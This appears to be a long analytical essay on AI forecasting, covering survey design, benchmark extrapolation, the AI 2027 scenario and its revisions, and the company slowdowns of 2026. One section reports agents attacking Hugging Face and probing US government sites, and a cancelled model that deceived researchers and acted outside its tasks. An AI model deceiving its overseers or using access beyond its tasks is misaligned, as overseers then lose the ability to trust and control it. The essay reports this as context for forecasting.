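A dispute over another LEAP question shows how easily people can misread a written forecast. FRI described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. FRI's report originally stated that the average expert gave this scenario a 23 percent chance of best matching the outcome.

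Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, noticed that FRI had asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario in December 2030, rather than how probable each scenario was. That share of votes can differ a lot from the probability.

Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 25 percent chance. She expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10 percent to choose it if it doesn't. On average, she should expect a share of 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 10 = 30 percent, but the single most likely share is 10 percent. Both differ from her 25 percent probability, and a reader who sees only her answer can't work back to that probability.

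FRI asked experts to predict how the panel would vote in 2030 because votes can be counted, which lets FRI reward accuracy. Nobody can objectively settle which scenario "best matches" the world. After the criticism, FRI corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose "rapid". The correction could not fix answers from people who had misread the question. At least one respondent later admitted to having answered as if it were about probability, and nobody knows how many others did.

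Bouchard's original complaint was that even the slow scenario assumes a lot, including household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Panelists who expected less had no option to choose. The problem affects one of the report's 18 questions and none of the forecasts in the table above. But that question was the closest to what most readers want to know, so it was the one they were most likely to quote.

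### Todd's ranking of forecasters

In October 2026, Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had done better but had still expected progress to be too slow. Company leaders were nearly the only group that had been too optimistic, and only slightly. According to Todd, someone who assumed that leaders' six-month predictions would come true in "six to 18" months would have done pretty well.

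Amodei's prediction about code barely fits this rule if he meant Anthropic's merged code, but Musk's prediction for the end of 2025 doesn't fit. The range is also wide, since a company that hears "six months" and plans for anything up to 18 is allowing for three times the predicted wait.

Leaders also had an advantage in this comparison because they chose what to predict. LEAP's panelists had to answer whatever FRI asked, including questions about benchmarks they had never heard of. A fair ranking would require leaders to answer the same questions, and none has published answers to them.

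The gap between superforecasters and experts is smaller than the ranking suggests. In LEAP's first waves, the two groups' forecasts were statistically indistinguishable on 69 percent of questions about AI progress. Superforecasters expected less progress on 26 percent and more on 4 percent. By the spring of 2026, they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability in 2028, two years earlier than experts expected. Since the previous summer, superforecasters had also raised their estimate of AI's impact on society by about twice as much as experts had. They started with lower expectations but seem to have reacted more strongly to the evidence.

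Todd also graded his own forecasts. He had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts, and AI passed that score a year early. He gave a 7 percent chance that AI would solve a famous open math problem by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. His forecast of a six-hour time horizon at 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026 looked about right in October. His median revenue forecast for the frontier companies at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may have been too high. OpenAI's $50 billion and the $100 billion that Reuters' sources expect from Anthropic total $150 billion.

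He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment, but almost everyone underestimated its benchmark results, mathematical ability and revenue.

AI Digest's readers are an exception even on benchmarks. By January 2025, their median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of that year was 40 percent. Seven months later, Todd and most of LEAP's panel expected a lower score than that at the end of 2026. The readers were more accurate, although the panelists had stronger credentials and more recent information. The readers' median was partly luck, as the difference between forecasts made before and after o3 shows. But the readers also followed AI news closely, and most of them answered after o3's result came out.

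### When two percentage points are a big improvement

One reason Todd gives for his early mistakes is that AI had started improving faster in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether this would last. So he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but AI stayed on the new one.

The other reason is that Todd hadn't fully appreciated that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise in a benchmark score from 2 to 4 percent is the same size as one from 10 to 20 percent, not one from 10 to 12. For a similar reason, OpenAI used the logarithm of the pass rate to forecast GPT-4's coding score.

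A plain logarithm works only for low scores, since a model that scores 60 percent can't double its score. The usual solution is to measure progress in log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the score as a fraction, so p / (1 − p) is the number of problems solved for each one failed. A model at 2 percent solves one problem for every 49 it fails, and a model at 4 percent solves one for every 24, so the odds roughly double. On this scale, going from 2 to 4 percent is a rise of 0.71, from 10 to 20 percent is a rise of 0.81, and from 10 to 12 percent is a rise of only 0.20.

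This scale suits benchmarks because most have some easy problems, some very hard ones and many in between. As a model improves steadily, its score rises slowly at first, quickly through the middle and slowly again near the top. Log-odds can turn that S-shaped curve into a nearly straight line, which is easier to extend.

FrontierMath shows how much the choice of scale can change a forecast. The best score rose from 2 percent in November 2024 to 40.7 percent at the end of 2025. Extending that trend to September 2026 gives about 67 percent in percentage points and 89 percent in log-odds. The actual score was 94 percent.

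The calculation is easy to get right in hindsight, though. Starting from o3's 24 percent in December 2024, instead of the 2 percent a month earlier, gives a much slower rise during 2025. Extending that slower trend in log-odds gives only 55 percent in September 2026. A forecaster at the end of 2025 had no obvious way to know whether to count o3's jump as part of the trend or as a one-time event.

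The method also fails near the top of a benchmark that contains mistakes. Epoch AI mentions estimates that 5 to 10 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are faulty. If no model can solve those, scores will level off at 90 to 95 percent however good the models get, and a straight line in log-odds will eventually rise above that limit.

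## The AI 2027 scenario and its revisions

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story about an imaginary AI company. It gives figures for the company's revenue, computing power and research speed in each period. The story connects these predictions, whereas people who answer surveys take one question at a time and can predict high benchmark scores without working out what those scores would lead to. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project have since graded the early chapters and changed their forecast dates several times.

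### What the scenario predicted

The authors named the company OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and put its rivals three to nine months behind.

| Period | What happens | Speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI assistants stumble, while coding agents begin to change programming | |
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain builds the largest data centers yet and trains a model that is good at AI research | |
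| Early 2026 | AI automates much of the coding | 1.5× |
| Mid-2026 | China starts merging its AI research into one group | |
| Late 2026 | AI takes some jobs, and OpenBrain's revenue for the year is $35 billion | |
| Early 2027 | AI nearly matches the top research engineers, and China steals the model | 3× |
| March 2027 | AI can do any coding task as well as the best engineer, faster and more cheaply | 4× |
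| June 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute usefully | 10× |
| September 2027 | AI is a better AI researcher than any human | 50× |
| December 2027 | AI is much better than the best human at every cognitive task | |

A speed of 1.5× means that a week of research with AI yields as much as a week and a half without it. This speed applies only to progress on algorithms. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to more compute, which AI researchers can't speed up in the same way, so making algorithmic progress ten times as fast makes overall progress only about five times as fast.

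The AI 2027 team considered 2027 the most likely single year for all this, but their medians were later. The title led many readers to think the team expected it in 2027. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario's prose, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 and that the rest of the team's were later. He suggested reading the scenario as "what an 80th percentile fast scenario looks like".

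A scenario in which every step takes its most likely time is usually too fast overall. Suppose a project has ten steps, and each has a 60 percent chance of taking one month and a 40 percent chance of taking four. If a writer always picks the likelier outcome, the project finishes in ten months. The chance of that is 0.6 percent, and the most likely total is 22 months. AI 2027 could have this problem because it was written one period at a time, though it was restarted after a complete draft was thrown out, and there was also a model to check its dates against.

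### From task lengths to a date

The forecasting model started from METR's time horizons. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how an AI model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50 percent. The 80 percent horizon, defined the same way, is much shorter.

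If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it has grown from H₀ to

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

The forecast depends heavily on the doubling time, d. Over two years, the horizon grows 64-fold if d is four months, about 21-fold if it is 5.5 months, and only 11-fold if it is seven months. Starting from an 80 percent horizon of 1.5 hours, a four-month doubling time leads to tasks of more than two working weeks, and a 5.5-month doubling time to tasks of about four working days. At the time of the forecast, METR's data supported a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2024 and four months from 2024 on, but the four-month figure rested on only a few models.

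AI 2027 also allowed for a trend that speeds up. If an AI that could replace a company's programmers needs an 80 percent horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, getting there from 1.5 hours takes a little over ten doublings. At a constant four months per doubling, that is about 42 months. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, it is 27 months, and if each takes 20 percent less, it is 18. After three doublings, the constant path and the 10 percent path are only about a month apart, so it takes years of data to tell which one AI is on.

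The 2,000-hour threshold is also uncertain. METR's tasks are tidier than real work, so the authors added an estimate of how long AI would take to close the remaining gap. To estimate the time from each later milestone to the next, they guessed how long human researchers would need without AI and divided by how much AI would speed them up. For example, a step that would take people three years would take about five months if AI made the research seven times as fast. The authors thought the events of 2027 could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster than the scenario describes.

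### How the authors graded themselves

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with actual events. It estimated a "pace of progress" for each quantity, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the leading company's valuation in the scenario reaches $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, so its pace was one third.

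Overall, they found that events were moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, so they averaged within each category first to keep compute from dominating. A plain average of the 15 gives 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent. As more data came in, they raised their estimate to about 75 percent in July 2026, and to a range of 70 to 90 percent in August.

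A pace of 65 percent is close to what Kokotajlo expected. His median was the middle of 2028, a year later than the scenario's date of mid-2027, which corresponds to a pace of about 69 percent measured from April 2025. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, which corresponds to less than 40 percent, so events were moving much faster than he had expected.

Such an average also mixes quantities of very different importance. The dates in 2027 depend on AI speeding up AI research, and on that measure the authors found the scenario well behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research when they wrote the scenario.

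The best-known AI 2027 graph also contained a mistake, because its curve for time horizons didn't come from the forecast's model. METR's 80 percent time horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, but 1.04 times the pace of a curve the model did produce. Readers who saw only the published graph would have thought that AI progress was behind the forecast, when it was roughly matching the model's prediction.

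AI 2027 underestimated revenue. It forecast that the leading company would reach $18 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. The forecast for 2026 was further off. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months, so even if its fourth quarter only matches its third, its revenue for the year will be about $50 billion, over 40 percent more than OpenBrain's $35 billion. Still, this was better than the forecast by AI Digest's readers.

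The AI Futures Project considers the scenario's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate and its section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", mostly wrong. Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones, close to the six months in the scenario, but the group saw no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects. The race between American companies was also closer than the group had imagined, with the leader zero to two months ahead.

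### Later, then earlier

During 2025 the authors moved their dates back. A July revision of their model added a year and a half to its median for the superhuman coder. Since then they have mostly forecast a slightly easier milestone, the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their medians for it moved earlier in 2026:

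| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the April change. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four because new models had kept to the faster trend. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him, so he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

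With a starting point of 1.5 hours, the simple formula gives a wait of 66 months using the old numbers and 42 using the new ones. The change in doubling time accounts for 18 of the 24 months saved. Kokotajlo's full model gives earlier dates than this formula because its trend can speed up. He had data for the change in doubling time, but he lowered the threshold based on his judgment of how good one model seemed.

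By August, the authors no longer wanted to rely mainly on time horizons, because it was unclear what horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would. They added two other methods. The one they preferred uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so they extended the trend in uplift minus 1. If that quantity doubles every d months, the wait until uplift rises from u to a required level U is

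d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Reaching the required uplift would then take 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. Shortening the doubling time to 3.5 months moves the date to November 2027, while lowering the current uplift to 1.2 instead moves it to the spring of 2029.

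All of these inputs are uncertain. A METR experiment found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but this is probably too low because many developers refused to take part, since they might have had to work without AI. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 in one survey and 4 in another seven months later. Taken literally, those answers imply a doubling time of about two months, but people who like a tool may overestimate how much it helps them.

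The second new method extrapolated the relationship between a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, and the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called this "somewhat encouraging" in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident as a result. But the methods weren't independent, because they ran inside the same model with the same assumptions about compute. The same people also chose the inputs, and they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously picked values that confirmed what they already believed.

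### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast). METR is funded by donations, though AI companies also give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

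The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny, scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got a ratio of only 1.4 when it included other developers' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been understated, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

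Outsiders who saw only the released models could reasonably have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that those models also fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no change in the trend. Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain. It thought other causes had probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. These are a new kind of model, and their arrival does not show that AI was doing the research.

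In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted passages including METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of what might hold progress back. METR quotes Anthropic as saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", and adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

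Doubling overall progress would require a much larger speedup of the researchers themselves. Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast, because growth in compute contributes the rest of progress and hasn't sped up. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to

√(labor × experiment compute)

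If compute stays the same, labor must therefore rise by the square of the speedup, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's best guess for the current figure is about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

That is hard to reconcile with the August forecast, in which Kokotajlo put the uplift for coding alone at 2. Research also includes work that AI speeds up less than coding, so the uplift for research as a whole should be lower than for coding, not five times higher. Either the August estimate was far too low, or AI is responsible for less of Anthropic's acceleration than METR thinks.

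### The November update

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's estimate as its main evidence. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4 percent.

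Kokotajlo and his coauthors all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. The term means roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected this soonest, had previously given it a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

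They tried several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the old model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

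The agreement is again less impressive than it looks, because most of these methods depend on data from Anthropic. The last method also relies on model runs that the authors had considered very unlikely three months earlier. They ran their model many times with different inputs and kept only the runs in which AI's speedup in November matched METR's figure. If the model was wrong about how likely these runs were, it may also be wrong about what happens next in them. When the authors also required a speedup of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later. They looked for the cause of the model's failure and reached no firm conclusion.

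The update also depends on using the middle of METR's range. If Anthropic's progress is 1.3 times as fast, AI's contribution is a speedup of about 1.24 times. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that, according to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected for this year, so it would hardly have justified changing anyone's forecast date.

### Naam's comparison with real work

Eleven days after the update, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that such forecasts overestimate what AI can do outside benchmarks. OpenAI and Google had published success rates for tasks that their own staff gave to AI. Ramez Naam used these to estimate an 80 percent time horizon for real work, and compared it with three other figures:

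| Compared with the horizon for real work | At OpenAI | At Google |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark horizon estimated for the same model | 33 times as long | 41 times |
| Horizon in *AI 2027* | 111 times | 114 times |
| Benchmark horizon estimated for the best model on 1 September | 133 times | 177 times |

The last row uses a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, so the horizon for real work must be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

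His short horizon is consistent with OpenAI's data. In October, the success rate was 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours and 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. A METR-style curve through these two points reaches 80 percent at about 16 minutes, which is close to his figure, though two points are very few for a curve.

The figure of 133 is much weaker. The 26.7 hours is an estimate based on ECI scores, not a METR measurement. METR's result for Mythos Preview in May was 3.1 hours, and a four-month doubling time would bring that to about six hours in September. The ratio would then be 30, close to the 33 that Naam finds when he compares like with like.

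Some of the remaining gap exists because METR times newcomers to a project, who are slower than OpenAI's own staff. Real requests can also be impossible, or too vague for anyone to complete alone. If 15 percent of OpenAI's tasks were like that, the 80 percent horizon on the others would be about 34 minutes, twice the figure for all tasks. Impossible tasks could therefore reduce a 30-fold gap to about 15-fold, but they can't explain all of it. Critics raised the problem of impossible tasks with Naam, along with doubts about the ECI and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies, and he responds to all three in an addendum.

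Whether real work is falling further behind depends on the success rate one chooses. Fitting the same curve to OpenAI's success rates for March (23 and 13 percent) gives an 80 percent horizon of about 13 minutes, so that horizon hardly grew in seven months, as Naam says. But the 50 percent horizon grew from about 50 minutes to more than two hours, doubling roughly every five months, which is fairly close to METR's trend. OpenAI's agents were getting better at long tasks but were still unreliable on short ones.

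A company that wants to replace its engineers needs reliability, so Naam's 80 percent is closer to the right standard for the automated coder, and perhaps too lenient. But an agent that fails half the time can still be very useful for speeding up research if an engineer notices the failures quickly.

The objection is also stronger against *AI 2027* than against the November update. *AI 2027* plotted progress on benchmark tasks and allowed separately for the gap between those tasks and real work. A gap as large as Naam's suggests that the allowance was too small. But the November update relies mainly on Anthropic's rate of progress, and Naam has no comparable data from Anthropic. He calls the company's redactions irresponsible for that reason.

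### What the revisions say about the model

Forecasters who use evidence well should change their dates often, but nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next change. If Kokotajlo had expected in August to name an earlier date in November, he should have named it in August. Musk's changes are predictable because his dates keep moving later. The AI Futures Project's dates moved later in 2025 and then earlier three times in 2026. If each direction is equally likely, three moves in a row go the same way a quarter of the time, so the 2026 run isn't much evidence of bias.

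The size of the November revision is more worrying. If METR is right, an event that Kokotajlo's model gave less than a 4 percent chance happened within three months, which means a Brier score of at least 0.92. In August, Lifland's 80 percent range for the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. He now thinks a more demanding milestone will probably arrive in 2027, earlier than nearly all of that 43-year range.

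Detailed models can fail this way because one or two inputs largely determine their results. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Alexander's review of an earlier forecast by Cotra. Alexander wrote that Cotra had been nearly right about spending on AI and the price of computing power, but had assumed that algorithms improve by 30 percent a year when the true figure was about 200 percent. The speedup from AI seems to be such an input in the AI Futures Project's model, and nobody outside the companies can measure it well.

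The authors publish their inputs, keep their old forecasts online and admit their errors, so anyone can see where they went wrong. Their frequent revisions are a sign of responsiveness, but no single date is reliable enough to plan around. Between the start of 2026 and August, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved up by about two years, the time it takes to build a large data center.

The November forecast may also be hard to judge, because since August the authors have forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, but a company has held back a model or a government has intervened, they can say that this condition wasn't met.

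## Delayed models in autumn 2026: predicting what companies decide

The AI Futures Project assumed in its November forecast that nobody would deliberately slow AI down. But OpenAI had already cancelled a model it had planned to release in October, and by the end of November Anthropic had postponed training its next model. Technology and money largely determine whether a company can build a model by a given date, but whether the company trains and releases it also depends on a few executives, who can change their minds within weeks.

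### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counted 1,224 signatories a day later. The signatories wanted the means to slow down if it became necessary, but weren't asking anyone to slow down yet.

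Fortune (2026) reports that a series of incidents with rogue AI agents prompted the statement. In the best-known one, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The statement also rests on the leading companies' forecast that they "could be close to automating AI research".

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours, consistent with their earlier positions. OpenAI had already proposed an international body that could slow AI development, The Decoder reported. In June, Anthropic had written that a pause by one company "accomplishes much less" than a joint one because it would only change who was in the lead (News Times, 2026). When Anthropic loosened its safety policy, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, had said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors pressed ahead (Fortune, 2026).

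A forecaster relying on these statements would have expected both companies to support a joint slowdown but neither to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) took the same view on 30 July. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better by not cooperating. Eight days later, OpenAI slowed the release of its next model without waiting for anyone else.

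### The model OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that Astra had "critical" abilities in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company had also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. In mid-August, Anthropic was still insisting that it didn't need to slow down (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). By 2 September, Fortune was reporting recent training pauses at both companies.

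These delays were short. OpenAI restarted its large run on 28 August and began releasing the model, now named GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, less than four weeks after slowing it down. Two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, followed later that month.

OpenAI stopped again on 25 September, when it paused training of its latest models hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites. Three days later, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) explains in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In internal tests, the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks.

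OpenAI itself had made a forecast of this kind when it announced the September pause, saying it expected to have to "hit pause" again, as Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Because the forecast has no deadline, it can't be proved wrong. OpenAI may also have already known how GPT-6.1 Astra had done in its tests. In an alternative ending of *AI 2027*, the leading company slows down because of evidence that its AI is misaligned, but not until late 2027.

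Counting past pauses gives a rough forecast. OpenAI had halted training twice in three months. If pauses came at random at that rate, the chance of at least one more in the next three months would be 86 percent. But two pauses are very little data for estimating a rate, and pauses don't come at random. A company that has just tightened its safeguards may be less likely to need another pause soon, or more likely to notice a reason for one.

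Whether a forecast about a delayed model comes true depends a lot on its wording. "OpenAI will release GPT-6.1 Astra by 31 October" was false, but "OpenAI will release a successor to GPT-6 Astra by 30 November" was true because GPT-6.2 Astra was out by then.

### Anthropic postpones a training run

On 30 November, Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from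 pre-training, reinforcement learning and related work to projects such as alignment.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). This is meant as a first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. If Anthropic trains such a model every four months, its researchers will be without the newest one about 12 percent of the time. They will still have the previous model, so research should slow by less than 12 percent.

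All this is far from Kaplan's position, but Amodei had announced the change of direction in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", partly because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer. Readers should have raised their estimate of the chance that Anthropic would delay something. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so a question about whether Anthropic would "pause" might have led to an argument about what the word meant.

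It isn't clear how much the delay hurts Anthropic. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company had finished pre-training some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Anthropic had also been short of compute, so postponing a large run may have freed machines for customers. Another commenter points out that Anthropic has made other sacrifices, such as moving researchers to safety work, which are harder to explain as part of a normal schedule. The January start is also a forecast, and Amodei's "at least" allows for a later date.

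### OpenAI proposes limits

Later the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI argued that cautious companies need shared rules so that they aren't left behind. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's own September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

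This was easier to predict than the cancelled model. In September, Altman had asked the UN Security Council for shared standards, and Pachocki had written that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). A week before the essay, he had proposed using perplexity to define the limits.

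Perplexity is 1 divided by the typical probability that a model gives to the right next token. On the made-up scaling curve for GPT-4-style forecasts, it falls from 9 at 1,000 units of compute to 7 at a million. Companies can predict it before training, so forecasters with access to their curves could estimate when a perplexity limit would start to constrain companies. But reinforcement learning can make a model more capable without improving its perplexity, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a much stronger model. The proposal also doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

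Calls for caution and fast releases went on side by side:

| 2026 | Holding back | Moving ahead |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI slows Astra's release and keeps a large run on hold | OpenAI restarts the run |
| September | OpenAI pauses training and cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna |
| October and November | Anthropic postpones its next training run | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 |

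Someone who tracked only released models would hardly have noticed the delays. Anthropic's delay affects a model that customers don't have yet, so it may not show up in public results until well into 2027.

### Forecasts with an "if"

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event if something else happens, such as "60 percent by the end of next year, if there is no deliberate slowdown". Most forecasts of AI's abilities are conditional, even when forecasters leave out the "if". Trend lines come from years in which companies mostly trained models as fast as they could, and extending them assumes that companies will keep doing so. A scaling law predicts how well a model will perform if someone trains it. Grace's surveys asked when milestones would be feasible, whether or not any company chose to reach them.

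To get an overall probability, a forecaster needs two more numbers: the chance of the event if there is a slowdown, and the chance of a slowdown. Suppose these are 20 percent and 25 percent. Then there is a 75 percent chance of no slowdown, and

overall probability = 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 45% + 5% = 50%

Different people can supply the numbers. An AI researcher may be the best judge of the 60 and 20 percent, and a superforecaster with a good record on politics may be better at estimating the 25 percent. But the 50 percent is meaningless unless they both mean the same thing by "slowdown". The researcher might be thinking of a two-year halt, for example, and the superforecaster of any delay longer than a month.

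The delays of 2026 were much too short to lower the probability to the 20 percent in this example. Suppose that without a slowdown, the probability of reaching the milestone rises by two percentage points with each extra month. A six-week delay would then lower it from 60 to 57 percent, and only a delay of about 20 months would lower it to 20 percent. A better forecast might therefore have three branches, for no delay, a delay of weeks and a delay of years.

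It is also tempting to subtract 20 from 60 and conclude that a slowdown lowers the chance by 40 points. But companies are more likely to slow down when AI is improving quickly, as they did in 2026, so the two numbers describe different situations. Suppose AI is equally likely to be on a fast or a slow path:

| | Fast path | Slow path |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a slowdown | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of the milestone without a slowdown | 90% | 40% |
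| Chance of the milestone with a slowdown | 25% | 0% |

These numbers also imply a 25 percent chance of a slowdown. The chance of reaching the milestone is 60 percent without a slowdown and 20 percent with one, a difference of 40 points. But slowing down lowers that chance by 65 points on the fast path and 40 on the slow path, or about 53 on average. A government deciding whether to impose a slowdown would need the average of about 53 points.

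Conditional forecasts are harder to score, because a slowdown voids them rather than making them wrong. Forecasters have to define a slowdown in advance, for example as a delay of at least six months at every leading company. Otherwise, they could use a delay as short as Anthropic's to excuse a wrong forecast.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast that dangerous AI is near may frighten companies or governments into slowing down, which makes the forecast less likely to come true. Suppose, in the example above, that the chance of a slowdown is half the probability the forecaster publishes. If she publishes 60 percent, the chance of a slowdown is 30 percent, and the real probability of the milestone is only 48 percent. If she publishes 48 percent instead, people worry less and the real probability is just over 50 percent. Only a forecast of 50 percent is still correct after people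 react to it.

Forecasters rarely know how people will react, so they can't do this calculation in practice. They can also always excuse a failed forecast by claiming that the warning worked. The claim is more believable if someone who slowed down names the forecast as a reason.

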